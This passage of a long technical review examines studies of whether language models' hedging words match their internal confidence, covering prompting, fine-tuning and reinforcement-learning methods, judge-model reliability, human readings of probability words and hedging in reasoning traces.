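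The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, draws on research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A strong model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) receives a description of a strategy and writes ten system prompts that follow it. The most successful strategy is to tell the model being tested that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can detect its own confidence accurately, and to give it seventeen hedges with a number for each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.11 for "highly unlikely".

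Liu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on PopQA. Where the prompts by GPT-4o and Claude gave different results, the table shows both.

| Model | Simple request | List of hedges only | Metacognition text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
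| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Scores reach 0.75 with the metacognitive text and only 0.69 without it. The paper calls the text crucial, but the list alone accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o-Mini's improvement. For Llama, the text alone raises the score as much as the text and list together.

The list may also raise a model's score without improving its sense of its own confidence. The list assigns 0.687 to "probably" and 0.507 to "about even", and the judge's scoring examples assign 0.689 and 0.506 to the same phrases. A model given the list therefore has almost the exact number the judge will assign to each phrase.

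With MetaFaith prompts, the fourteen instruction-tuned models averaged between 0.63 and 0.69 across all ten sets. This is clearly better than with the simple request, but a model that hedged every answer with "probably" would score 0.71 if its confidence covered the whole scale. Liu and colleagues report no rank correlations for these prompts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hedging the answers the models were less confident in.

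Some of the largest improvements started from the suspiciously low scores. The headline 61% increase was for Tulu3 70B, whose average rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Its starting average included scores of 0.13 and 0.14 on two multiple-choice sets. Gemini's average rose from 0.53 to 0.65, partly because its HaluEval score rose from 0.00 to 0.68. On the other nine sets, its average rose about half as much, from 0.59 to 0.65.

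In 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that MetaFaith prompts largely preserve accuracy. In 2026, Liu and colleagues, a team whose five members all worked on the 2025 paper, wrote that metacognitive prompting "degrades task accuracy". In the 2025 results, accuracy rose for nine models, fell for four and stayed level for one, with an average rise of about one percentage point. Qwen2.5 7B gained eight points and two OLMo models lost four each. The main comparison in the 2026 paper gives before-and-after figures for two models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31% to 28%, as it had in the 2025 paper, and Qwen3 8B fell from 55% to 51%. The effect seems to depend on the model, so anyone using such a prompt should measure accuracy again.

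### Training a model on its own hedged answers

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead trains the model on answers that already carry suitable hedges. It needs questions but no answer key. The researchers build each training example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
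2. Split the answer into assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion from how many of its other answers contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge that matches the confidence.
5. Put the hedged assertions together as a new answer.

The fourth step uses a fixed scale of nine phrases based on research into how people read them. The scale runs from "impossible" for a confidence of up to 0.1, through "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55, to "certain" above 0.9.

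The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and turned each into a training example. Suppose a model asked about *The Dress* names Harold Pinter five times, Alex van Warmerdam four times and someone else once. Each Pinter answer agrees with four of the nine others, so its confidence is 4/9, and it is reworded to say it is "possible" that Pinter wrote the screenplay. Each van Warmerdam answer has a confidence of 3/9 and becomes "somewhat doubtful". The remaining answer becomes "impossible". FUT is meant to change the wording of the answers without changing how often the model gives each one. Half of the training examples still name Pinter, so a model that learned them perfectly would name him as often as before.

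One version of FUT uses another model to work the hedge into the sentence. Another version, which takes less compute, adds a short sentence at the end, such as "It is likely." For each version, the researchers trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on other questions. GPT-5 judged the results.

| cMFG on PopQA | No request | Asked to hedge | FUT, hedge inside the sentence | FUT, hedge at the end |
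|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

With the hedge inside the sentence, both OLMo models scored above the 0.75 limit for constant hedges. The 13B model did almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. It also scored 0.80 after training with a different set of phrases. For that test, the researchers rewrote the judge's examples with the new phrases, so the judge and the trained model again shared a vocabulary.

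Training with FUT lowered the 13B model's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version of FUT. When Liu and colleagues later applied FUT to Qwen3 8B in 2026, its accuracy across their ten tasks fell from 55% to 38%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 31%. FUT is meant to leave a model's answers unchanged, but it evidently doesn't do so for every model and task.

Another problem, which Yona and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, is that training examples are fixed, whereas the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. If further training teaches the model who wrote *The Dress*, an example that says "possible" becomes wrong. FUT's examples start out correct because they come from the model it is about to train, but they go out of date as the model changes.

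### Reinforcement learning with self-ratings

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale examples because it scores answers that the model has just produced. In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues used it to train models that state a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turns the numbers into hedges, so the trained model doesn't choose the final wording.

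For each training question, the model writes 32 answers. These serve two purposes: the training method ranks them against one another, and their agreement gives the intrinsic confidence that the stated numbers should match. For an answer with N sentences, stated confidences c and measured confidences g, the faithfulness reward is:

r = (1/N) × Σ (1 − (c − g)²)

This reward has a weight of 12, two rewards for using the right format have a weight of 3 each, and factual calibration and correctness have a weight of 1 each. The method makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the average of the 32 and less likely to produce the others.

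The new element is a self-rating. The researchers show the model its own answer and ask, on a scale from 0 to 1, how sure it is that the confidence it stated matches its true confidence. They compare this rating, F_pred, with F_gold, the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.1 of the measured one:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

If an answer is more faithful than average, they multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage over the other answers by 1 + Z. Suppose a two-sentence answer states confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, and the measured values are 0.85 and 0.30. Its faithfulness reward is about 0.95. Only the first stated confidence is within 0.1 of its measured value, so F_gold is 0.5. If the model rates itself 0.9, Z is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. An accurate self-rating of 0.5 would give the full multiplier of 2.

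The researchers also used self-ratings to choose the 2,000 PopQA questions for training. Half were the questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest, and the other half had the lowest ratings. The table shows the average results on the ten tasks from the 2025 study.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B, cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
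| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the multiplier, confidence in numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With the multiplier, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These are the strongest results of the three methods. Both small models did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70 with a metacognitive prompt. The trained models also got 0.81 to 0.84 on the original cMFG, scores that no constant hedge could reach.

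The comparison for Llama is flawed. The scores before training and with the MetaFaith prompt match the 2025 paper's figures task by task, and those were cMFG scores, not cMFG*. The gap between 0.67 and 0.84 is too wide for the difference in metrics to change the ranking, but its exact size is uncertain.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from accurate self-rating. Qwen scored 0.83 with the multiplier and 0.51 without it. However, Liu and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning without the multiplier often led models to produce gibberish after a badly formed confidence tag, so some of Qwen's low score may reflect broken output. For Llama, the multiplier raised the average from 0.77 to 0.84 when it used the squared gap between the two ratings. With the plain gap, the average was 0.77, the same as with no multiplier. If accurate self-rating were the main cause, the plain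 gap should have helped too, since it also rewards accurate ratings.

The multiplier might work only by giving more weight to faithful answers. A model that always rated itself 1.0 would earn the full bonus whenever all its stated confidences were close enough, without any self-monitoring. In one early experiment, raising the weight on faithfulness from 12 to 25 lowered Llama's score on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.57, which counts against this explanation. But a larger overall weight also increases the penalty for unfaithful answers, which the multiplier doesn't do. Liu and colleagues report that the models' self-ratings became more accurate during training, but that could also happen if the ratings stayed high while the answers improved.

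### Self-monitoring or a learned style

A higher score shows that a model's hedges match its repeated answers more closely, but not how the model produces them. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. On PopQA such a rule could work fairly well, because models tend to have less information about obscure people. It would fail on an obscure person about whom the model had plenty of information, or on a little-known fact about a famous one.

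The example answers from FUT count against the simplest form of this explanation. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained OLMo model said in several samples that it was very likely Woody Allen. In another sample, it gave a garbled name and called it "almost impossible". A rule based only on the question would have produced the same hedge each time. The model might still be following a rule based on how familiar a name looks beside a film title.

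Liu and colleagues emphasize that their reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions but improved faithfulness on mathematics and multiple-choice science, where a rule about rare names would be little help. However, an earlier fine-tuning step had already shown the models 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, labelled with measured confidence. Without this step, Llama still averaged about 0.8, while Qwen dropped from 0.83 to about 0.69. Llama's result is the better evidence for a general ability, though mathematics problems also have surface cues, such as length.

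Yona and colleagues list three approaches that could separate self-monitoring from style. The most direct is concept injection, which they credit to a 2025 paper by Lindsey. An experimenter alters the model's internal activity to create a known state, then checks whether the model's reports about itself change to match. To test hedging, the experimenter would make the model less sure of an answer without changing the question. If the model then hedged more, its hedging would depend on something internal. A model that was only following a rule about rare names would hedge as much as before, because the name hasn't changed.

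Another approach is to have two models predict the same behaviour. Model A predicts its own behaviour, such as whether it will repeat an answer, and model B predicts A's behaviour when given examples of it. If B does just as well, A's predictions require only information available to an outsider. If A does better, it may have private access to its own state, unless it is simply the stronger predictor. Swapping the roles helps to rule out that explanation, because if both models have private access, each should predict itself better than the other does. For this approach, Yona and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' *Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection*, whose title states its conclusion.

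The third approach uses games that a model can win only by acting on its confidence. It might earn points for answering correctly but do better by passing a question to a partner when it is likely to be wrong. Sounding cautious earns no points. The game still needs a control for difficulty, because a model that passed on every question about a rare name would also do well. Ackerman's 2026 paper on such games is cautiously titled *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

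A positive result on one of these tests wouldn't show that MetaFaith, FUT or reinforcement learning gets a model to base its hedges on self-monitoring. A model that can monitor itself might still choose its hedges by a simpler rule, if that rule was easier to learn. Researchers would have to test the hedges themselves, before and after training. Even a basic test would be informative. It could use questions about equally obscure people and check whether the model still hedges more on the ones where its answers vary.

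## Whose reading of the hedge words counts

To compare "probably" with a model's confidence, a tester has to turn the word into a number. The tester can ask people how they read it, have a judge model estimate how people would read it, or work out how confident the tested model usually is when it writes "probably". This choice can change whether the model's hedging counts as faithful. In one survey, the median reader took "probably" to mean 70%. When the open model Qwen3 32B used the word on a set of science questions, its average confidence was 96%. By the survey's measure, the model's wording was too cautious, but it could still inform a reader who knew how the model uses the word.

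### How people read the words

Several studies of faithfulness check their judge models against the same small survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019). Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked contacts on social media to put a percentage on each of 17 phrases, and 123 people replied, most of them undergraduates. The table gives some of the results.

| Phrase | Median | Middle half of answers |
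|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% |

A score based on the median reading of a hedge doesn't account for differences between readers. Suppose a model is 75% confident and writes "we believe". The hedge gets a perfect score because the median reading is also 75%. But a quarter of the people surveyed put the phrase at 65% or lower and another quarter put it at 85% or higher, so about half of them would misjudge the model's confidence by at least 10 points.

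The survey also leaves out "I think", "might" and "possibly", so the 0.8 for "I think" in the 2024 judge's examples can't come from it. Its numbers are rough, since about 86% of the answers ended in 0 or 5. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) has a much larger set of readings, from more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz on 19 phrases. The quiz also asked which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability, and it repeated one pair to see how often people contradicted themselves. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that these people also rounded heavily, with more than half of the estimates being multiples of 10. Because the individual quiz answers are public, a tester could score a hedge against each reader separately and report the spread.

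Average readings are most misleading for "possible". Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of probability words and found an average reading of about 37% for "possible". But Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. If a model with a confidence of 0.37 wrote "possible", it would match the average, but few readers would take the word to mean 37%. The Faithful Uncertainty Tuning method trained models to write "possible" for confidences from 0.4 to 0.55, but readers in the lower cluster would take the word as close to a denial.

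Readings also depend on the event described. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments by Wallsten and colleagues (1986) in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a common event. By that finding, readers would give "likely" a higher number for a common drug side effect than for a rare one. Later experiments found a similar increase for events with severe consequences. A table with one number per phrase can't capture either effect.

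Another problem is how to score combinations such as "I'm not sure, but I think". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, average the values of the hedges in a sentence. They take these values from a table of 115 phrases, which they compiled from earlier studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They base the averaging on Budescu and Wallsten (1995), who found that people tend to average several probability words in one statement.

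Readers may not follow an official dictionary of hedge words. Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed one in 1964 that set "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points. A later study asked 23 NATO officers what such phrases meant in sentences about a Soviet invasion. The officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it.

### How well judge models imitate readers

A judge model can score any wording, including phrases that no survey covers, but models interpret some hedge words differently from people. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a percentage on each of 11 probability words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher percentages to all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at 37%. None of the 19 models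 was from the Gemini family, which most of the faithfulness studies use for judging.

Petridis and colleagues showed the hedge words without claims. Belem and colleagues, whose 2024 study they summarize, paired hedges with statements and found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement. People did this too, but much less. A judge should score "Harold Pinter probably wrote it" from the wording alone, but its view of who wrote the screenplay may affect the score. If the judge and the tested model have learned similar facts, this bias would make decisiveness appear to follow confidence more closely than it does.

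Researchers check a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The short answers contain hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. The long texts come from a separate collection that people had rated for assertiveness.

| Judging set-up | Short answers | Long texts |
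|---|---|---|
| 2024 set-up, retested in 2025 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Revised prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one text at a time (2026) | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 texts at a time (2026) | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one text at a time (2026) | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 texts at a time (2026) | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The 2025 figures come from Liu and colleagues in *MetaFaith* and the 2026 figures from Gani and colleagues. Procedural details can matter a great deal. Flash-Lite agreed with people far better on short answers when given 20 of them in one prompt, perhaps because it could compare the hedges, but it did worse on long texts. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. When Liu and Cohan compared eight judges on long texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest correlation, at 0.68, while GPT-5 had 0.55.

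The figure of 0.21 is a serious problem for the 2024 study, but it may not describe the judge used there. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, which Liu and colleagues did not include among the judges they tried in 2025. The retest is also hard to reconstruct. Liu and colleagues describe a sample of 300 answers and report a rank correlation of 0.063 with a p-value of 0.03, but a correlation that small would need roughly 1,200 answers to reach that p-value.

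Yona and colleagues' original check was more lenient. They added hedges to 100 answers and compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the survey's middle range. Averaging hides errors on individual answers. A judge that scored "likely" at 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half would look accurate. But averaging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If random errors produced a correlation of 0.21 for single answers, averaging about six answers per phrase would raise it to only about 0.47.

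The better figures for short answers are partly circular, because the judge's prompt already includes guidance on 12 of the 17 phrases tested. The prompt in *MetaFaith*, which Gani and colleagues reused almost unchanged, gives scored examples for four of the survey's phrases ("little chance", "we doubt", "probably" and "about even"). It also ranks eight more in pairs, for instance by placing "likely" above "probable".

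The revised prompt also departs from the original 2024 definition of decisiveness, which was the probability that a reader would assign to a claim. The new prompt measures how assertive a statement sounds, and one of its examples gives 0.267 to a scientific sentence containing "likely", a word that survey readers took to mean a 70% probability. An assertive sentence can give a claim a very low probability, as "It is highly unlikely that Pinter wrote it" does.

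The finding that models don't hedge under a standard prompt holds despite these problems, because any reasonable judge would score a plain statement near 1. The weak correlation that Yona and colleagues found between decisiveness and confidence is much less certain. If the judge's scores really correlated at only 0.21 with human readings, and its errors were unrelated to the model's confidence, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.17. If the judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with human readings instead, it would be measured as about 0.70.

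Judge errors also lower the scores of models that hedge well. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on short answers, the mean squared error was 0.019, or a typical error of about 0.14. A model with perfect hedges would then score around 0.9. Scoring more answers wouldn't remove this loss, because the faithfulness formula counts an error in either direction as a gap. Small differences between models or prompts in the 2025 study, such as 0.59 against 0.61, could easily come from the judge giving too high or too low a score to a phrase that one model uses often.

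### What a hedge means when the model uses it

Testing hedges with surveys or judges assumes that a model's words should mean what people take them to mean. Liu and Cohan consider the objection that a model might reliably write "perhaps" when its confidence is high. It would score poorly against human readings, but someone who had learned how it uses hedge words could still tell how sure it was.

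To look for such a code, Liu and Cohan measured what they call marker internal confidence, or MIC. This is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses a particular hedge. For a hedge E, used in S sentences by one model on one set of questions, the formula is:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

The sum runs over those S sentences, and conf(s) is the model's confidence in sentence s. Liu and Cohan estimated this confidence from 20 further answers, as in *MetaFaith*. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its MIC for "I think" would be 0.7, and nobody would have to decide what the phrase means to a reader to calculate it.

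Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 question sets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, discarded sentences with more than one, and kept only hedges that a model used at least ten times. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker with its own value. The table gives their seven measures for three models, along with the ranking after they removed unhedged sentences.

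| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when predicting confidence from the hedge, same task | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Error with hedge values taken from another task | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Variation of one hedge's value across tasks | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Variation between hedges within one task | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between tasks on the ranking of hedges | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
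| Ranking agreement without unhedged sentences | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Correlation of hedge values with accuracy across tasks | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of hedge values with cMFG across tasks | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.68 |

The meaning of a hedge is fairly stable within a task. Someone who knew GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge on a set of questions could predict its confidence in new answers from that set with an average error of 0.11. But a model whose confidence hardly varies would be easy to predict without looking at its hedges, so this is weaker evidence for a code than it seems. None of the seven measures compares the error with the error of a guess that ignores the hedge.

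The meaning of hedge words shifts across tasks. GPT-5's error rises from 0.11 to 0.26 when the values for those words come from a different set of questions. Some of the values for Qwen3 32B show how large the shifts can be. SimpleQA and PopQA contain factual questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and HaluEval tests hallucination detection.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
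|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" on a science question signals more confidence than "probably" on a question about an obscure film. For most models, the same hedge signals more confidence on tasks where accuracy is higher, so the shifts partly reflect how difficult the questions are. Readers could allow for some of this if they knew which questions were easy for the model, but they were supposed to learn much of that from the hedge.

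The hedges' average confidence values are also close together. On PopQA, the six hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3 32B have averages from only 0.50 to 0.66, and the confidence behind "probably" alone has a standard deviation of 0.18. Confidence in an individual answer can be far from the average for its hedge. Qwen3 32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although its confidence in that answer was 1.00 and the average for "uncertain" was 0.35.

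Both rows on variation in the main table give the standard deviation as a share of the average, so they can be compared directly. In 12 of the 13 models, the value of a single hedge varied more across tasks than the values of different hedges varied within a task. By this measure, the type of question is at least as informative about a model's confidence as the model's choice of hedge.

The ranking of hedges looks more stable. For most models, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.68 or higher, so a hedge that signalled more confidence than another on one task usually did so on the next. But much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

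The correlations with cMFG are harder to interpret. They are negative for most of the larger models, which Liu and Cohan take as further evidence that people and models use hedges differently. But empty bins can lower a strong model's cMFG on easy questions, where its hedges have high values, so the correlation could be negative even if the model's wording was good.

Liu and Cohan used the same method to test a prompt similar to the metacognitive prompts that raised cMFG in *MetaFaith*, but without the list of hedges. The variation between hedges within a task fell for all four models they tested, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hedges became less distinct, so the higher cMFG scores probably came from wording that was closer to the right level of certainty on average.

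These results answer much of the private-code objection. If models had a stable code that human-based scores missed, the values would carry over from one task to another, but for most of these models they carry over poorly. A model could still have a rough code within a single task, or one that relies on combinations such as "I'm not sure, but I think", because Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with more than one hedge. The automatic extraction of hedges also added some noise. In one GPT-5 answer about cold oceans, it counted "often" as a hedge, although the word there describes how frequently something happens.

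Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 a list of hedging phrases to use, then predicted which answers were right from the numbers people assign to those phrases. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics. They then fitted a separate number to each phrase for each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. The fitted numbers predicted correctness better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that need many. Unlike MIC, they reflect how often the model is right when it uses a phrase, which can differ from how consistently it repeats the answer. Software can apply these numbers automatically, but a person would have to learn a new set for every model.

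## Hedging inside long reasoning: three measures of confidence that disagree

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often write phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "I'm not sure" along the way. Gani and colleagues tested whether these phrases reflect the model's confidence. They scored the wording of each reasoning step and compared the score with three estimates of the model's confidence at that step.

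The study covers seven models and five sets of questions: competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (HLE), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and short stories that require several steps of inference (MuSR). It applies all three estimates on all five sets to only two models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The other five appear in smaller comparisons on two sets each.

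### Resampling from a fixed beginning

The usual measure of sampling consistency compares repeated answers to the same question. This doesn't work for single steps of reasoning, because a second run may divide the problem differently, try another method first or skip a step, so step 12 of one run may have no counterpart in the next. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so a different step 12 may only show that the two runs diverged at step 3.

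Gani and colleagues therefore keep the beginning of the reasoning fixed. They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines. To test step 12, for example, they give the model the question and its own first 11 steps, then let it continue ten times, for up to 200 tokens each. A small judge model checks whether the original step 12 is consistent with each continuation. If it is consistent with seven, the step's confidence is 0.7. Because every step needs ten continuations, they test at most 20 steps per run, always including the first and the last. Testing up to 100 steps per run gave almost the same overall scores.

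Because the continuations share a fixed beginning, the number measures how much they agree given the earlier steps. Suppose a model wrongly assumes in step 3 that a triangle has a right angle. By step 12 the assumption is part of the fixed text, so all ten continuations may build on it. Step 12 could then get a confidence of 1.0, even if a fresh run would have made a different assumption and reached a different answer.

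An extreme example is a MuSR question that asks where a man would look for a logbook that someone else has moved to the cockpit dashboard. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, wrongly chose the dashboard and got a confidence of 1.00. The 8B DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps, correctly chose the passenger cabin and got 0.54. Long reasoning contains many small steps that could have gone differently without changing the answer.

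Ten continuations also give a rougher estimate than the usual 20 answers. If confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, perfectly chosen wording would score about 0.90 with ten continuations, compared with 0.93 with 20 answers.

### Two estimates from word probabilities

The other two estimators need no repeated runs. DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next word-pieces. For the k most likely candidates, the confidence at one position is:

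C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(j)

When one candidate is much more probable than the rest, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so C is high. Gani and colleagues compute C from the top five candidates, average it over the step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1.

The result lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability. If the top candidate has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, the score is only 0.46. It rises to 0.92 if the top candidate has 99.96% and the others have 0.01% each. Gani and colleagues chose to divide by 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments. Dividing by 10 would have lowered every score below the cap by a fifth, changing the gap between the score and the decisiveness of the wording. The steps would have stayed in almost the same order, so rank correlations are safer than faithfulness scores.

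The third estimator, Recurrent Confidence Chain or RCC, comes from Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*. Gani and colleagues describe it as a measure based on hidden states, the model's internal activity as it processes text. But the numbers it averages are again word probabilities. The hidden states only decide which word-pieces count, by picking out those that are closely related to something in the previous step. RCC then mixes the step's own score, q, with the score p carried over from earlier steps:

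p(now) = 0.4 × q + 0.6 × p(before)

Suppose RCC, the running score, is 0.9 and the model reaches a doubtful step with a q of 0.4. RCC falls only to 0.70, and if q returns to 0.9 at the next step, RCC rises only to 0.78. Judged against RCC, a hedge that matched the doubtful step's q exactly would look 0.3 too cautious, and plain wording on the next step would look too bold. Mao and Venkat carry doubt forward deliberately because they want to predict whether the final answer is right, and an early weak step can spoil it. But the delay is a drawback when judging how a single step is worded.

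### One text, three verdicts

The table compares the three estimators. The first column of numbers gives the rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and its confidence, averaged over models, tasks and prompts. The other two columns give each model's average cMFG*, the version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model has.

| Estimator | Correlation with decisiveness, by step | cMFG*, DeepSeek 8B | cMFG*, QwQ-32B |
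|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DeepConf | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The choice of estimator changes which model looks more faithful and which tasks a model seems sure about. Of the five sets, QwQ-32B's average confidence is lowest on MuSR under RCC, but second highest there under sampling consistency. The two estimators tend to rank QwQ's averages across the five sets in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6.

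The three measures disagree just as clearly on a single text. One LegalBench question asks whether a sentence from a judgment overrules an earlier ruling. QwQ-32B described the matter as speculative in its reasoning, which had an average decisiveness of 0.57. The model's confidence was 0.68 under DeepConf, 0.73 under RCC and 0.88 under sampling consistency, so the same text had faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively.

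QwQ's final answer to that question was an unhedged "No", which was correct. For models that separate their reasoning from their answer, Gani and colleagues score only the reasoning, so someone who read only the answer would see none of the hedges being scored.

DeepConf's higher correlation may be partly circular. Fu and colleagues noticed that words like "wait" and "however" are low-confidence word-pieces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) measured the effect in a small reasoning model. On competition problems, confidence at words such as "Wait" fell to 1.3 standard deviations below the run's average and took about 50 word-pieces to recover. The dip had the same shape whether the run's answer was right or wrong. Opening a step with "Wait" therefore tends to lower both its DeepConf score and its decisiveness score, even if the model has not become less sure of its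 answer. Recalculating DeepConf without these dips would show how much of the correlation remains.

### The best score went to a model that always sounds sure

The highest cMFG* in the study is 0.91, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, on AIME problems under RCC. The model sounded certain almost all the time, with an average decisiveness of 0.97, and its confidence under RCC was also almost always high, averaging 0.94.

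As with a constant hedge, the high score is hardly evidence that the model can express doubt. The model was probably also wrong about most of these problems, since two larger models from the same family solved only 10% and 11% of recent AIME problems in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025).

A narrow range of confidence causes a second problem, because cMFG* weights each group of runs by the width of its confidence range. Suppose 999 of 1,000 runs have a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, and one run has 0.35. If the runs are split into ten groups of 100, the lowest group stretches from 0.35 to about 0.86 and gets about 85% of the total weight. The model's score then depends mostly on those 100 runs, even though 99 of them have a confidence close to that of the other 900.

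### More hesitant wording after reasoning training

Gani and colleagues studied how reasoning training affects hedging by comparing two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the averages before and after this training.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | cMFG* under RCC |
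|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

The Llama model came to sound much less sure, while both estimates of its confidence stayed level or rose. It seems to have learned DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without a matching drop in confidence. The result for Qwen is less clear. Its DeepConf confidence fell by 0.09 on both sets, so a little of the extra caution may have been justified. Gani and colleagues don't report sampling consistency for this comparison.

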